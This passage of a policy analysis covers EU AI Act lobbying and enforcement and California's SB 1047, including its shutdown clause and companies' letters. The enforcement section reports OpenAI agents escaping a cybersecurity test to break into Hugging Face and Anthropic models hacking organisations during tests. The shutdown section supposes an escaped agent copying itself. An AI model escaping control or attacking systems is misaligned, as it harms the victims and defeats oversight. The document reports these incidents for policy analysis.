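| No penalties at first | France, Germany and Italy, 2023 | Partly granted, since fines became possible a year after the duties began |

### How far the records prove influence

Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, who read OpenAI's white paper for TIME, concluded that "they got what they asked for." The records prove the request and the table supports her on the outcome, but neither proves that OpenAI caused it. TIME's documents show that the white paper went to Commission and Council officials, but the disputed amendment disappeared from Parliament's text. Google and Microsoft had also lobbied for lighter duties on model makers. Legislators also had their own reason to drop the amendment, since a high-risk label for any text that looks human would have covered many harmless uses.

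The link to OpenAI's lobbying is stronger for the exemption for assistive tools. Legislators added it after OpenAI raised the issue, and Leufer judged that it "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". But it applies to any developer whose system only helps with a decision, and many other companies would have wanted it.

The evidence shows that Mistral and Aleph Alpha had access and a motive, and that Mensch's argument closely matched the governments' paper, which came out two days after his statement. But the paper names no company, and ministers who wanted a domestic AI industry might have reached the same position without much prompting. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a campaign group that opposes business influence on EU policy, claimed that the two start-ups and large technology firms had "successfully captured" the process. That is a strong claim, given that the governments lost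 their two main demands, though lobbying could still have shifted the compromise. Meyer called the Commission's late-November text, which kept only documentation and official monitoring for the most powerful models, "weak sauce" compared with Parliament's position. The final Act went further, but the Verfassungsblog scholars complained that it still did not require security testing of all foundation models.

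Meeting counts are even weaker evidence of influence. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) drew on internal documents and lobbying data. The group found that in 2023, corporate interests accounted for 66% of MEPs' meetings on the Act and 86% of the meetings that senior Commission officials held. These figures show who got meetings, but not what anyone said or which clause changed afterward, and they combine companies that wanted different things.

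### Who signed the Code of Practice

The Act describes model developers' duties only briefly, so the Commission asked independent experts to write a detailed Code of Practice. It appeared on 10 July 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary and gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the law. The safety chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk.

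Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to set their own risk limits, to test their models for specified dangers, including loss of control and help with biological weapons, and to proceed with a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. This closely resembles the Seoul promise, except that a public authority can now question a company's judgement, because the company is relying on the code as evidence that it complies with the law. Signatories also accept reporting deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

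Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* accused large technology companies of using special access to weaken the code while experts were drafting it. In July 2025 a coalition of European companies asked the EU to delay the Act's main duties for two years. BeBeez, reposting a Sifted report, listed Mistral's founders among the signatories. Mistral nevertheless signed the code, as did OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

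Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote on LinkedIn that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond what the AI Act required. xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said on X that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the code would badly damage innovation, and that the copyright provisions overreached.

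Meta must still comply with the law in some other way, as must xAI on transparency and copyright. Because the law applied either way, signing was a modest sacrifice. A company that signed accepted more detailed duties but got a clearer idea of what would satisfy the Commission. xAI's choice fits Musk's warnings, since it accepted the chapter about catastrophic risk and rejected the copyright chapter, though it gave up little by accepting safety terms that the law largely imposed anyway. Zuckerberg has never warned of catastrophe as Musk has, so Meta's refusal doesn't contradict a stated fear. Kaplan's objection about scope is specific enough to check against the Act's text.

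### The liability directive and the Omnibus

The AI Act lets the Commission punish a developer but gives victims no compensation. In September 2022 the Commission had proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to make lawsuits easier. Claims under the directive would still have been based on negligence. But if a claimant showed that a developer had broken a relevant safety duty, a court could have presumed that this failure led to the AI system's harmful output unless the developer proved otherwise. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems.

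This would have mattered to the hospital in the earlier example of downstream misuse, because the evidence that skipping a safety test made a difference is on the developer's computers.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed directive because it expected no agreement. On the same day, at a summit in Paris, US Vice President JD Vance attacked heavy regulation of AI. Voss, who led Parliament's work on the directive, said that abandoning it would benefit only the big technology companies. Several member governments already doubted that Europe needed the directive, so the timing does not show that American pressure decided the matter. The withdrawal is also poor evidence about any single executive, because trade groups made much of the public case against the directive.

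The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 9 December 2026, imposes strict liability for defective products and expressly includes software. But only individuals can claim under it, for injury, damaged property or lost data. A patient hurt during the hospital's shutdown might have a case against the developer, though the hospital would not.

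The Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments to the AI Act, then postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for those inside regulated products. It also banned AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). An NGO analysis, reported in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Digital Omnibus reflects key lobbying messaging from large tech companies*, found that the proposals echoed the industry's arguments. Similar wording is weaker evidence of influence than a document showing that officials adopted a company's text. SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* put the EU lobbying spending of Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft at more than €35 million in 2025, a sum that covers all technology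 rules, not just AI.

The Omnibus did not change the timetable for general-purpose models, so frontier developers did not get the delay that Mistral's founders had requested, though they did get more time for any high-risk applications they sell themselves.

OpenAI's position had changed considerably by September 2026, when it asked the US Congress for mandatory testing, incident reporting and evaluations that a model must pass before release. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) described this as close to the structure that Brussels had "just agreed to thin out". The agreed cuts affected rules for high-risk uses more than those for frontier models. OpenAI was therefore asking Congress for several duties that it already had in Europe, so the request would add less to its burden, though a requirement to pass evaluations before release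 goes beyond the EU's rules.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers have longer to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties took effect. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and issue fines.

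The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives it as 24 August. One set concerned security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. A company that gives false, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine.

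By then the Commission had serious incidents to examine. In July, OpenAI agents had escaped a cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during tests. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that both companies told the Commission before the news became public. This early disclosure counts in their favour, but it was incomplete. On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that companies sometimes did not know what their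 own agents were doing.

These incidents exposed a possible gap in the law. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market, and the agents escaped while the companies were testing them. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official answered that the rules would not apply during testing but would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. If courts accept that interpretation, the Commission could act after an escape but would still have no clear power to stop a dangerous test beforehand, when a developer worried about losing control would most want someone to check its work.

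etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson said it was high time developers got their most advanced models under control, and that the Commission is building its own secure facilities to test them. Through late November, however, its known enforcement against frontier developers was limited to requests for information. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter from three advocacy groups, two MEPs and researchers including Stuart Russell that urged EU leaders to go further where necessary, up to fines and removal from the market. The signatories also asked for ways to verify developers' claims about computing power and test results, because the strictest duties still depend on what the companies report about themselves.

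## What California's SB 1047 would have required

Under California's SB 1047, companies' duties would have begun before they started training a model. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. Its three sponsors included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sister organisation of the group behind the 2023 statement on extinction risk. The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on 28 August and the Senate approved the final text the next day, according to Tech Policy Press. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

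Wiener amended the bill several times, so a company that opposed it in June was opposing a different version from the one that passed in August. The February version is the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), and the version that both houses passed is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). Most of the changes made the bill milder.

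### Which models it covered

The final bill covered a model if its training used more than 10²⁶ calculations and the developer reasonably estimated that this computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The computing threshold was ten times the EU's, so the 10,000 chips in the earlier example would take about 116 days to reach it. At an invented price of $3.60 an hour per chip, the run would cost $100 million. At $2 an hour it would cost about $56 million, and the bill would not have covered the model.

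As computing prices fell, larger and larger models would have cost less than $100 million to train, so the bill would not have covered them. From 2027 a state agency could have revised the computing threshold every year, but the cost threshold could have changed only with inflation unless legislators amended it.

The February text had no minimum cost. It also covered any model likely to match the benchmark scores of a 2024 model trained with 10²⁶ calculations, so a start-up that found a cheap way to build an equally capable model would have had the same duties as OpenAI. The final bill's minimum cost exempted such a start-up, even though its model might be just as dangerous. Altman had told the US Senate in 2023 that he preferred a threshold based on capability.

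Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model (adjusted its trained weights with additional data) using at least 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, at a cost above $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. Anyone below either threshold would have had no duties. The original developer would have stayed responsible for "covered model derivatives", which included plain copies and copies combined with other software.

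The bill's definition of a derivative appears to contain a drafting error. It includes a lightly fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so a copy stripped of its safeguards for $50,000 would not literally count. The bill's supporters evidently meant to include such copies, since their *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a derivative as any copy or modified version. A court might still have held the original developer responsible, because the bill required developers to test for what other people could do by modifying their models.

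### Critical harm and reasonable care

The bill was concerned with critical harm, meaning harm that a covered model or derivative "caused or materially enabled" in one of these forms:

- someone creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, and the model carried out the attacks or gave "precise instructions" for them;
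- a model acting with limited human oversight causes mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, through conduct that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it;
- some other grave harm to public safety and security is of comparable severity.

The bill did not define mass casualties, and the last item would have left much for judges to interpret. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm that the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model had not caused or materially enabled. The hospital in the earlier example would have lost far less than $500 million during its week offline, so that attack alone would not have been a critical harm.

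Before training, a developer would have had to protect the model against theft and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harm, including harm from versions that others had modified, and be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. The developer had to publish the protocol with limited redactions and show the attorney general the full text on request.

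Before releasing the model, or using it for anything except training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm and take reasonable care to install safeguards. The bill would have barred the developer from using or releasing the model if an unreasonable risk remained. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) thought the July version was unclear about companies that use models in-house, but the final wording covered a developer's own internal use. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, get a yearly outside audit.

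In judging reasonable care, a court would have considered how good the company's protocol was, whether the company followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the company had investigated the risks. The bill called these considerations "relevant but not conclusive", so a good protocol would not by itself have protected a company from liability. The comparison with other developers could have helped a careless company if similar developers were also careless.

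These duties overlap heavily with what companies had promised at Seoul in May 2024. In *SB 1047* (2024), staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argued that the required risk assessments broadly matched what developers "already claim to implement". If so, the bill would mainly have stopped a company that meant its promises from changing them or being the only judge of whether it had kept them.

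The February text would have barred developers from starting to train a model if an unreasonable risk remained that someone could use it to cause a critical harm, or that the model could do so itself. This was the closest SB 1047 came to requiring a pause. The committee's June summary does not list this requirement, and the final text restricted only use and release.

### The full-shutdown clause

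Before starting to train a covered model, a developer would have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". The bill defined this as stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of every covered model and derivative the developer controlled. It did not define "promptly" or "control".

SB 1047 would have required a developer to be able to shut down its chatbot in its own data centre and on servers it rented. If a bank ran a licensed copy on its own machines, whether the developer had to be able to stop that copy would probably have depended on whether the licence let it do so. The requirement would not have covered a copy stolen by a hacker, because the developer would not have controlled it. Most likely, it also would not have covered a copy that an escaped agent had made of itself on a stranger's servers, which is one of the emergencies for which people want a shutdown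 switch.

The developer decided when to use the switch. Its protocol had to describe the conditions for a shutdown in detail, but the developer chose them, and no official could order a shutdown without going to court. The developer also had to consider, "as appropriate", whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, but the bill did not say whether that risk should outweigh the danger of leaving the model running. If ambulance dispatchers relied on the model, for example, the developer might stop training and the public chatbot at once but give the dispatchers a few hours to switch to another system.

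The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down the machines that customer was using. This would have applied only to clusters capable of 10²⁰ calculations a second, or about 100,000 of the chips in the example above, so it would not have covered someone running a downloaded model on a few machines.

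A company that keeps its weights private could have met much of the shutdown clause easily, because it can already turn off its own machines. A company that publishes its weights cannot turn off other people's copies, because the weights are a file of numbers that anyone who has downloaded it can run without any connection to the developer. The developer could package the file with software that checks for a stop order, but users could load the weights into different software. A duty to stop every copy would therefore have amounted to a ban on publishing weights.

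The early wording gave open-weight developers some reason to fear that they would have to shut down released copies held by other people. The February text defined a full shutdown as stopping all copies on computers within the custody, control or possession of "a person", which did not clearly mean the developer. The June definition, as the committee summarised it, covered only derivatives that a developer controlled but put no such limit on the covered model itself. The committee told the "open source community" that it could "rest easy", because downloaded models would not contain a kill switch. The final text applied the limit to the covered model too, and the supporters' summary said that the duty did not extend to released copies in other people's hands.

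That settled the complaint about shutdown but not the harder problem for open-weight developers. A company that serves a model from its own computers can watch how people use it, repair a weak safeguard or withdraw the model. A company that publishes weights can't take them back, so it has to get the decision right before release. SB 1047 would have required it to take reasonable care that other people's modified versions did not enable a critical harm, even though removing a safeguard can be inexpensive. Supporters could reply that a release deserves more caution because it is irreversible. Both sides were right about the technical facts and disagreed about whether the benefits of open weights justified the risk.

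### Who could sue

Only the attorney general could have sued a developer for breaking the safety duties, although an employee who suffered retaliation for reporting a danger could have asked a court for protection. Victims of an AI disaster would have gained no new right to sue but kept all their existing rights.

The attorney general could have sought a civil penalty for a violation that, on or after 1 January 2026, caused death, injury, or damage to or theft of property, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. The harm did not have to reach $500 million. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a later violation. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximums would have been $20 million and $60 million. The EU's maximum of 3% of sales is $300 million for a company with $10 billion in sales.

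The attorney general could also have sought damages, punitive damages and court orders. A developer could not have used its contracts to shift liability for violations onto customers. A court could have held affiliated companies jointly liable if they had structured themselves to escape liability, for example by placing it in a poorly funded subsidiary. The bill did not require insurance, so damages greater than the whole group's worth could still have gone unpaid.

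### The August 2024 amendments

Wiener announced the largest set of changes on 15 August, after developers and others asked for revisions. Calvin listed them for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The fund sponsored the bill and had an interest in presenting the changes as clarifications, but several altered the bill's substance.

| Subject | Before | After |
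|---|---|---|
| Civil penalties | For any violation | Only after harm, or for an imminent risk to public safety |
| Court orders | Express power to order shutdown or deletion | Ordinary injunctions, with neither remedy named |
| Company certifications | False ones could be perjury | Statements to the attorney general, with no new crime |
| State oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | No division; three of its tasks go to an existing agency |
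| Oversight board | Five members | Nine, including experts in weapons and AI safety |
| Legal standard | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care", with factors for judging it |
| Fine-tuning | Computing threshold only | Computing threshold plus a cost above $10 million |
| Safety tests | Specified before training | Recorded before use or release |
| Safety plans and audits | Full copies to the division | Redacted copies published, full copies on request |
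| Auditors | Non-binding guidance | Binding rules, and penalties for false reports |
| Contractors' whistleblowers | Contractors need their own reporting process | Contractors may use the developer's |
| Causation | Less explicit | Developer's conduct must cause or materially enable the harm |
| Prices | Uniform public price lists | Requirement dropped |

The amendments also moved a planned public computing cluster, CalCompute, towards the University of California.

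The biggest concession was to narrow enforcement before harm occurred. Under the June text, the attorney general could seek a penalty for any violation, but a court could order deletion or shutdown only in response to harm or an imminent threat. The August text put a similar limit on penalties. A court could still issue an injunction before anyone was hurt, but Calvin explained that California law requires a threat of irreparable injury for that.

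Removing the Frontier Model Division left no specialist office to read every safety plan as it arrived. The existing Government Operations Agency would still have updated the computing thresholds, issued safety guidance and regulated auditors. Neither version of the bill would have created a licensing scheme like the one Altman had proposed to the US Senate, since even the division in the February version could not have refused a company permission to release a model.

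The standard of care had already loosened once. In February a developer that wanted to avoid most of the duties had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability. By spring, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, it had to provide "reasonable assurance" of this, and in June the committee proposed removing the exemption. The August change replaced reasonable assurance with reasonable care in the duties themselves. Because reasonable assurance concerns the result, a developer that had done everything sensible but still could not vouch for its model would have fallen short. The same developer might have met the standard of reasonable care, which concerns conduct, but it still could not have released the model if the remaining risk was unreasonable.

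### A cyberattack under the final text

Suppose a developer uses $200 million of computing power to train a covered model, and criminals then use the model to write software that takes 60 California hospitals offline for a week and causes $700 million of damage. The developer had committed in its protocol to test the model's hacking ability, but staff skipped the test to meet a launch date.

To win a penalty, the attorney general would have had to prove, to the usual civil standard of more likely than not, that:

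1. the model was above both the computing and the cost threshold;
2. the developer broke a duty, which the skipped test would show on its own, because the bill required companies to implement their protocols as written;
3. that violation caused the harm.

The third point is the difficult one, because the state would have had to show that the test would have revealed the danger, that the developer would then have added a safeguard or held the model back, and that this would have stopped the attack. The developer could have argued that the criminals would have used a rival's model instead, or that the software came from instructions any ordinary person could find, in which case the attack would not have counted as a critical harm. The second argument would have weakened a claim that the developer had released a model with an unreasonable risk, but it would not have excused the skipped test.

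The attorney general could have sued over the skipped test and won the penalty without proving $500 million of damage, because that threshold defined the kind of risk the developer had to guard against. The penalty for a first violation could not have exceeded $20 million, far less than the hospitals' losses, so most of the developer's financial exposure would have come from damages.

Under ordinary negligence law the hospitals could sue for those damages themselves, whatever the model cost to train, but they would have to prove carelessness and causation. The developer could also argue that it had no duty to prevent a stranger's crime. SB 1047 would have created an explicit duty to guard against such misuse, which the developer could not have disputed in a case brought by the state. The hospitals might have benefited too, since California courts can presume negligence when a defendant breaks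 a safety law meant to prevent that kind of injury. They would also have had a published protocol, audit reports and, if a court ordered disclosure, detailed test records to use as evidence. The supporters' summary said that the bill gave "more clarity than existing tort law", which is fair for a lawsuit after an attack.

The bill would have made a larger difference before any attack. If an employee had reported the skipped test then, the hospitals would have had no negligence claim because they had not yet suffered an injury. Under the final text, the attorney general could have demanded the full protocol, asked a court to stop the release if it threatened irreparable injury, and sought a penalty if the danger was imminent. The attorney general could have sought that penalty without proving any danger under the June text.

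## How AI companies responded to SB 1047

Carnegie Endowment (2024) judged that no other state effort to regulate AI had generated as much controversy as SB 1047. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all wrote letters about it. These letters are unusually good evidence of what the companies wanted, because they addressed a specific bill that had passed the state Senate 32 to 1 in May 2024 and might well become law. Google and Meta wrote before the bill was amended on 15 August, OpenAI wrote afterwards, and Anthropic wrote both before and after.

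### Google and Meta

Google and Meta wrote about SB 1047 in June, when the bill would still have required developers to give "reasonable assurance" and answer to a new Frontier Model Division. Alice Friend, Google's head of AI and emerging tech policy, told Assembly members and the governor's office that the bill would undercut innovation while doing little about known risks, according to *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024). The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quotes Google's claim that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. A legislative analysis listed Google as opposed unless amended, Meta as having "concerns" and IBM as fully opposed, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*.

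Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, wrote in a letter that no benchmarks existed for the safety testing the bill required and that the bill placed "unrealistic obligations" on open-source developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. A month earlier, in Seoul, Meta had promised to measure severe risks and say at what point it would consider them intolerable. The two positions are compatible only because the Seoul commitments let Meta choose its own tests.

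Sherman's argument about benchmarks had some force against the June version of the bill, which required reasonable assurance, but less against the final version, which required reasonable care. His argument about open-weight models still applied after every amendment. Wiener correctly replied that the bill did not ban open sourcing, but Meta would still have been responsible for modified copies it could not recall.

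### Investors and trade groups

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI developers, launched a website urging voters to lobby against the bill. The firm presented itself as a defender of startups against the market leaders. Transformer pointed out that no big technology company had publicly supported the bill and that Andreessen Horowitz owned a stake in OpenAI.

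Andreessen Horowitz's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, set out the firm's objections in a letter of 2 August (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). The firm was right about three flaws in the draft at that time: the shutdown duty covered models outside the developer's control, the bill set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, and executives had to certify risks under penalty of perjury. Legislators corrected all three before the final vote.

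Other objections were weaker. Ramaswamy argued that the $100 million threshold would catch startups because many had raised more than that, but the threshold applied to the cost of training a single model. He also predicted that the bill would soon cover many more startups because of Moore's law, the observation that computing gets steadily cheaper. That could have happened under the fine-tuning rule as it stood, but falling prices would have made models trained from scratch less likely to reach the $100 million threshold.

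He also warned that hackers could exploit a kill switch. The concern is fair for a remote stop built into a model, but a company shutting down its own servers doesn't create that vulnerability.

The startup incubator Y Combinator organised a letter claiming that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. The claim was based on the bill's perjury clause, which would have punished lying to the state. Y Combinator also argued that responsibility for misuse should rest "with those who abuse these tools", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Under that rule, the hospital in the earlier example could recover damages only from the criminals.

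Trade groups kept opposing the bill after the August amendments. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for a veto on 6 September, citing "untenable liability risks" and the bill's kill-switch requirement. In a letter to Governor Newsom, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the requirements premature and said they duplicated federal work. NetChoice (2024) called mass-casualty harms "theoretical" because nobody had yet caused such harm by misusing a model. SIIA (2024), a software trade group writing jointly with the Consumer Technology Association, argued that the threat of liability could not make models safe when no standards existed for measuring the risk.

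According to Transformer, every major developer, including OpenAI and Anthropic, either lobbied against SB 1047 or belonged to a group that did. Some of these groups took positions that contradicted earlier public statements by their members' leaders.

### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic's state policy lead, Hank Dempsey, wrote to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July. The company did not support the bill as it stood but promised to if legislators made all the changes it requested (Anthropic, 2024). If they made only some, it "may or may not" support the result.

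Anthropic's main proposal was to replace most pre-harm enforcement with deterrence. Each large developer would publish a safety plan and be honest about following it, but the state would not prescribe the plan's contents. If a weak plan materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

Dempsey thought AI developers had a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it, because they can train a model to refuse. He contrasted them with laptop makers, whom courts would not blame for a terrorist's attack because the makers cannot prevent it. This was a considerable concession, and the opposite of Y Combinator's position.

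The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the bill that both houses passed.

| Asked for in July | Got | Did not get |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-harm enforcement only for missing or ignored safety plans, false statements and imminent catastrophic risk | Penalties only after harm or for an imminent risk | An end to early injunctions for other violations |
| Quality of the safety plan as a factor in judging reasonable care | Yes | |
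| No Frontier Model Division | Yes | An end to its powers, some of which moved to another agency |
| Redacted public plans in place of filing with the state | Yes, with full copies for the attorney general on request | |
| No mention of perjury | Yes | |
| No uniform pricing rules | Yes | |
| Deletion of a model replaced by secure storage as a court remedy | No express power to order deletion | Secure storage as a named remedy |
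| Fine-tuning threshold of $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | The $10 million minimum | The 10% test |
| Whistleblower rules limited to employees and to safety plans | Simpler reporting rules for contractors | The narrower scope |
| No identity checks on large cloud customers | | The checks stayed |
| 15 days to report an incident | | The limit stayed at 72 hours |
| No catch-all category of critical harm | | The category stayed |

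Legislators weakened the bill's penalties more than Anthropic had asked. Anthropic's list of changes still allowed enforcement before any harm occurred if a developer failed to implement its own plan, like the developer in the earlier example that skipped its hacking test. Anthropic did not specify whether this enforcement could include fines or only court orders.

### OpenAI's letter and Wiener's reply

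OpenAI opposed the bill on 21 August, six days after the amendments and after months of contact with Wiener's staff. In a letter signed by its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, OpenAI (2024) argued that biological, chemical and nuclear risks were national security matters, which federal agencies had the expertise to handle. It added that states competing for the few available experts would spread them more thinly. Kwon also warned that a patchwork of state laws would weaken the United States against China, and that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California.

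Wiener answered the same day, in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), that the letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill". He is nearly right, though Kwon named three features: the safety protocols, enforcement by the attorney general, and a Board of Frontier Models inside a state agency. He objected to all three because California would be running them. He did not call the tests impractical, the shutdown duty burdensome, the standard of care vague or the penalties too high. If Congress had passed the same text, most of his letter would not have applied.

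Wiener then inferred that OpenAI appeared to accept the core duties as "reasonable and implementable". Kwon wrote only that OpenAI supported the intent behind some provisions. A company may also leave an objection out of a letter because it has a stronger one to make.

Wiener's other replies were uneven:

- On national security, he cited endorsements from a retired Air Force general and a former assistant defense secretary. Neither endorsement dealt with Kwon's claim that states would dilute scarce expertise.
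- On companies leaving, he said the bill covered anyone doing business in California, so moving would not help. That did not answer a related worry, which Kwon quoted from Representative Zoe Lofgren, that companies might simply not release models there.
- On waiting for Congress, he said that Congress had not acted and probably would not, and that by the same argument California would never have passed its data privacy law.

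The last reply was the strongest, and OpenAI's own examples support it. In his letter, Kwon listed three federal bills OpenAI had endorsed, which would give congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, widen access to AI research resources and fund AI education. As he described them, none imposed a duty on OpenAI. He also cited the voluntary White House commitments, which he said had "reinforced our existing practices". He did not mention the federal licensing agency that Altman had proposed to the Senate fifteen months earlier.

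Two former OpenAI employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, wrote that Altman supported regulation in general but opposed it "when actual regulation is on the table", according to Business Insider. An OpenAI spokesperson called this a mischaracterization of the company's position. That objection has some merit, since Altman had only ever asked for a federal regulator. But preferring a federal rule does not explain why the company endorsed only federal bills that lacked such a rule. OpenAI also did not hold to the principle that states should stay out. In August 2026 it asked California to strengthen a later safety law that it had also opposed, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI says California should strengthen its AI safety bill* (2026).

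### Anthropic's second letter

Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom on the day OpenAI's letter came out, and disagreed with its main argument. Anthropic (2024) accepted that federal rules might be best in theory but doubted that Congress would act in time, because serious misuse could be possible within one to three years. Amodei called the amended bill "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". He thought, without being certain, that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", and that companies like his could manage the cost of compliance.

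He listed three remaining concerns. The Government Operations Agency could set binding rules for the auditors who would judge whether developers had taken reasonable care, which he feared might bring back the prescriptive enforcement he had opposed. The attorney general could still seek injunctions over any part of the bill before harm occurred. The bill also kept the cloud customer checks, the 72-hour deadline and the broad whistleblower rules. He expected these burdens to be manageable if officials used judgment.

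Amodei never said that Anthropic supported the bill. Fortune (2024) reported that the company had declined to take an explicit side, and Silicon Republic listed Anthropic among the bill's opponents the day after he wrote.

### Did Anthropic improve the bill or weaken it?

The Nation (2024) called Anthropic's position the closest thing to industry support, but reported disappointment among AI safety groups. The critics' best evidence was Anthropic's own account of the danger. Dempsey had written that the private sector lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risk, and Amodei had said serious misuse could be as little as a year away. Some readers could not reconcile these statements with Anthropic's request to abolish the one specialist agency and remove most enforcement that could happen before a disaster.

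Deterrence is also weakest against harms larger than a company could pay for. Dempsey recommended his plan partly because honest skeptics could choose, "at their own peril", not to guard against risks they did not believe in, but most of the risk would have fallen on other people.

Anthropic defended its position by citing its experience. Its leaders, including Amodei, had spent months writing the industry's first safety policy of this kind, and applying it to a product launch for the first time still revealed many ambiguities. Dempsey inferred that an agency that had never built frontier models could easily mandate the wrong practices. Others suggested at the time that federal security agencies would matter far more than a small state office if only a few leading developers would soon have dangerous models. Wiener credited Anthropic with helping to refine the bill.

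Dempsey also predicted that a narrower bill would win broader support, but OpenAI, the trade groups and every other major opponent still opposed the amended text. The Senate passed it 29 to 9, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Scott Wiener's office, compared with 32 to 1 before the amendments. The unamended version might have done even worse, because the campaign against the bill had grown between the two votes.

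Both descriptions are partly accurate. Dropping the perjury clause and the pricing rules did not weaken the bill's safety protections, and it deprived opponents of good arguments. Abolishing the division and limiting penalties took away much of the state's ability to act before a disaster, when action would have been most useful against the risks Anthropic described.

### Musk and the employees

Musk posted on X that "all things considered" California should pass SB 1047. He called the decision a "tough call" and said that AI should be regulated like any other technology that poses a risk to the public, according to Fortune. His company xAI was training frontier models, so the bill would probably have applied to it.

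Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported on 9 September that around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also backed the bill. They wrote that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks. Current OpenAI, Google and Meta employees who signed were publicly contradicting their employer, which carries more personal risk than a chief executive's speech. But the total includes former employees and is a small share of the companies' workforces.

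Kokotajlo told The Markup that in 2022 Microsoft had given a few thousand users in India early access to an OpenAI model without approval. He believed the bill, which included whistleblower protections, would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly. Google, Meta and Microsoft said little about these protections in their letters.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. He said the bill could give the public a false sense of security because it regulated only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting. Mensch had made a similar argument against the EU's rules.

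In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Scott Wiener complained that Newsom's veto message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. The complaint is fair on coverage, since legislators had removed the February draft's clause on cheap but equally capable models. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had asked for wider coverage, and Andreessen Horowitz had complained that the bill covered too much.

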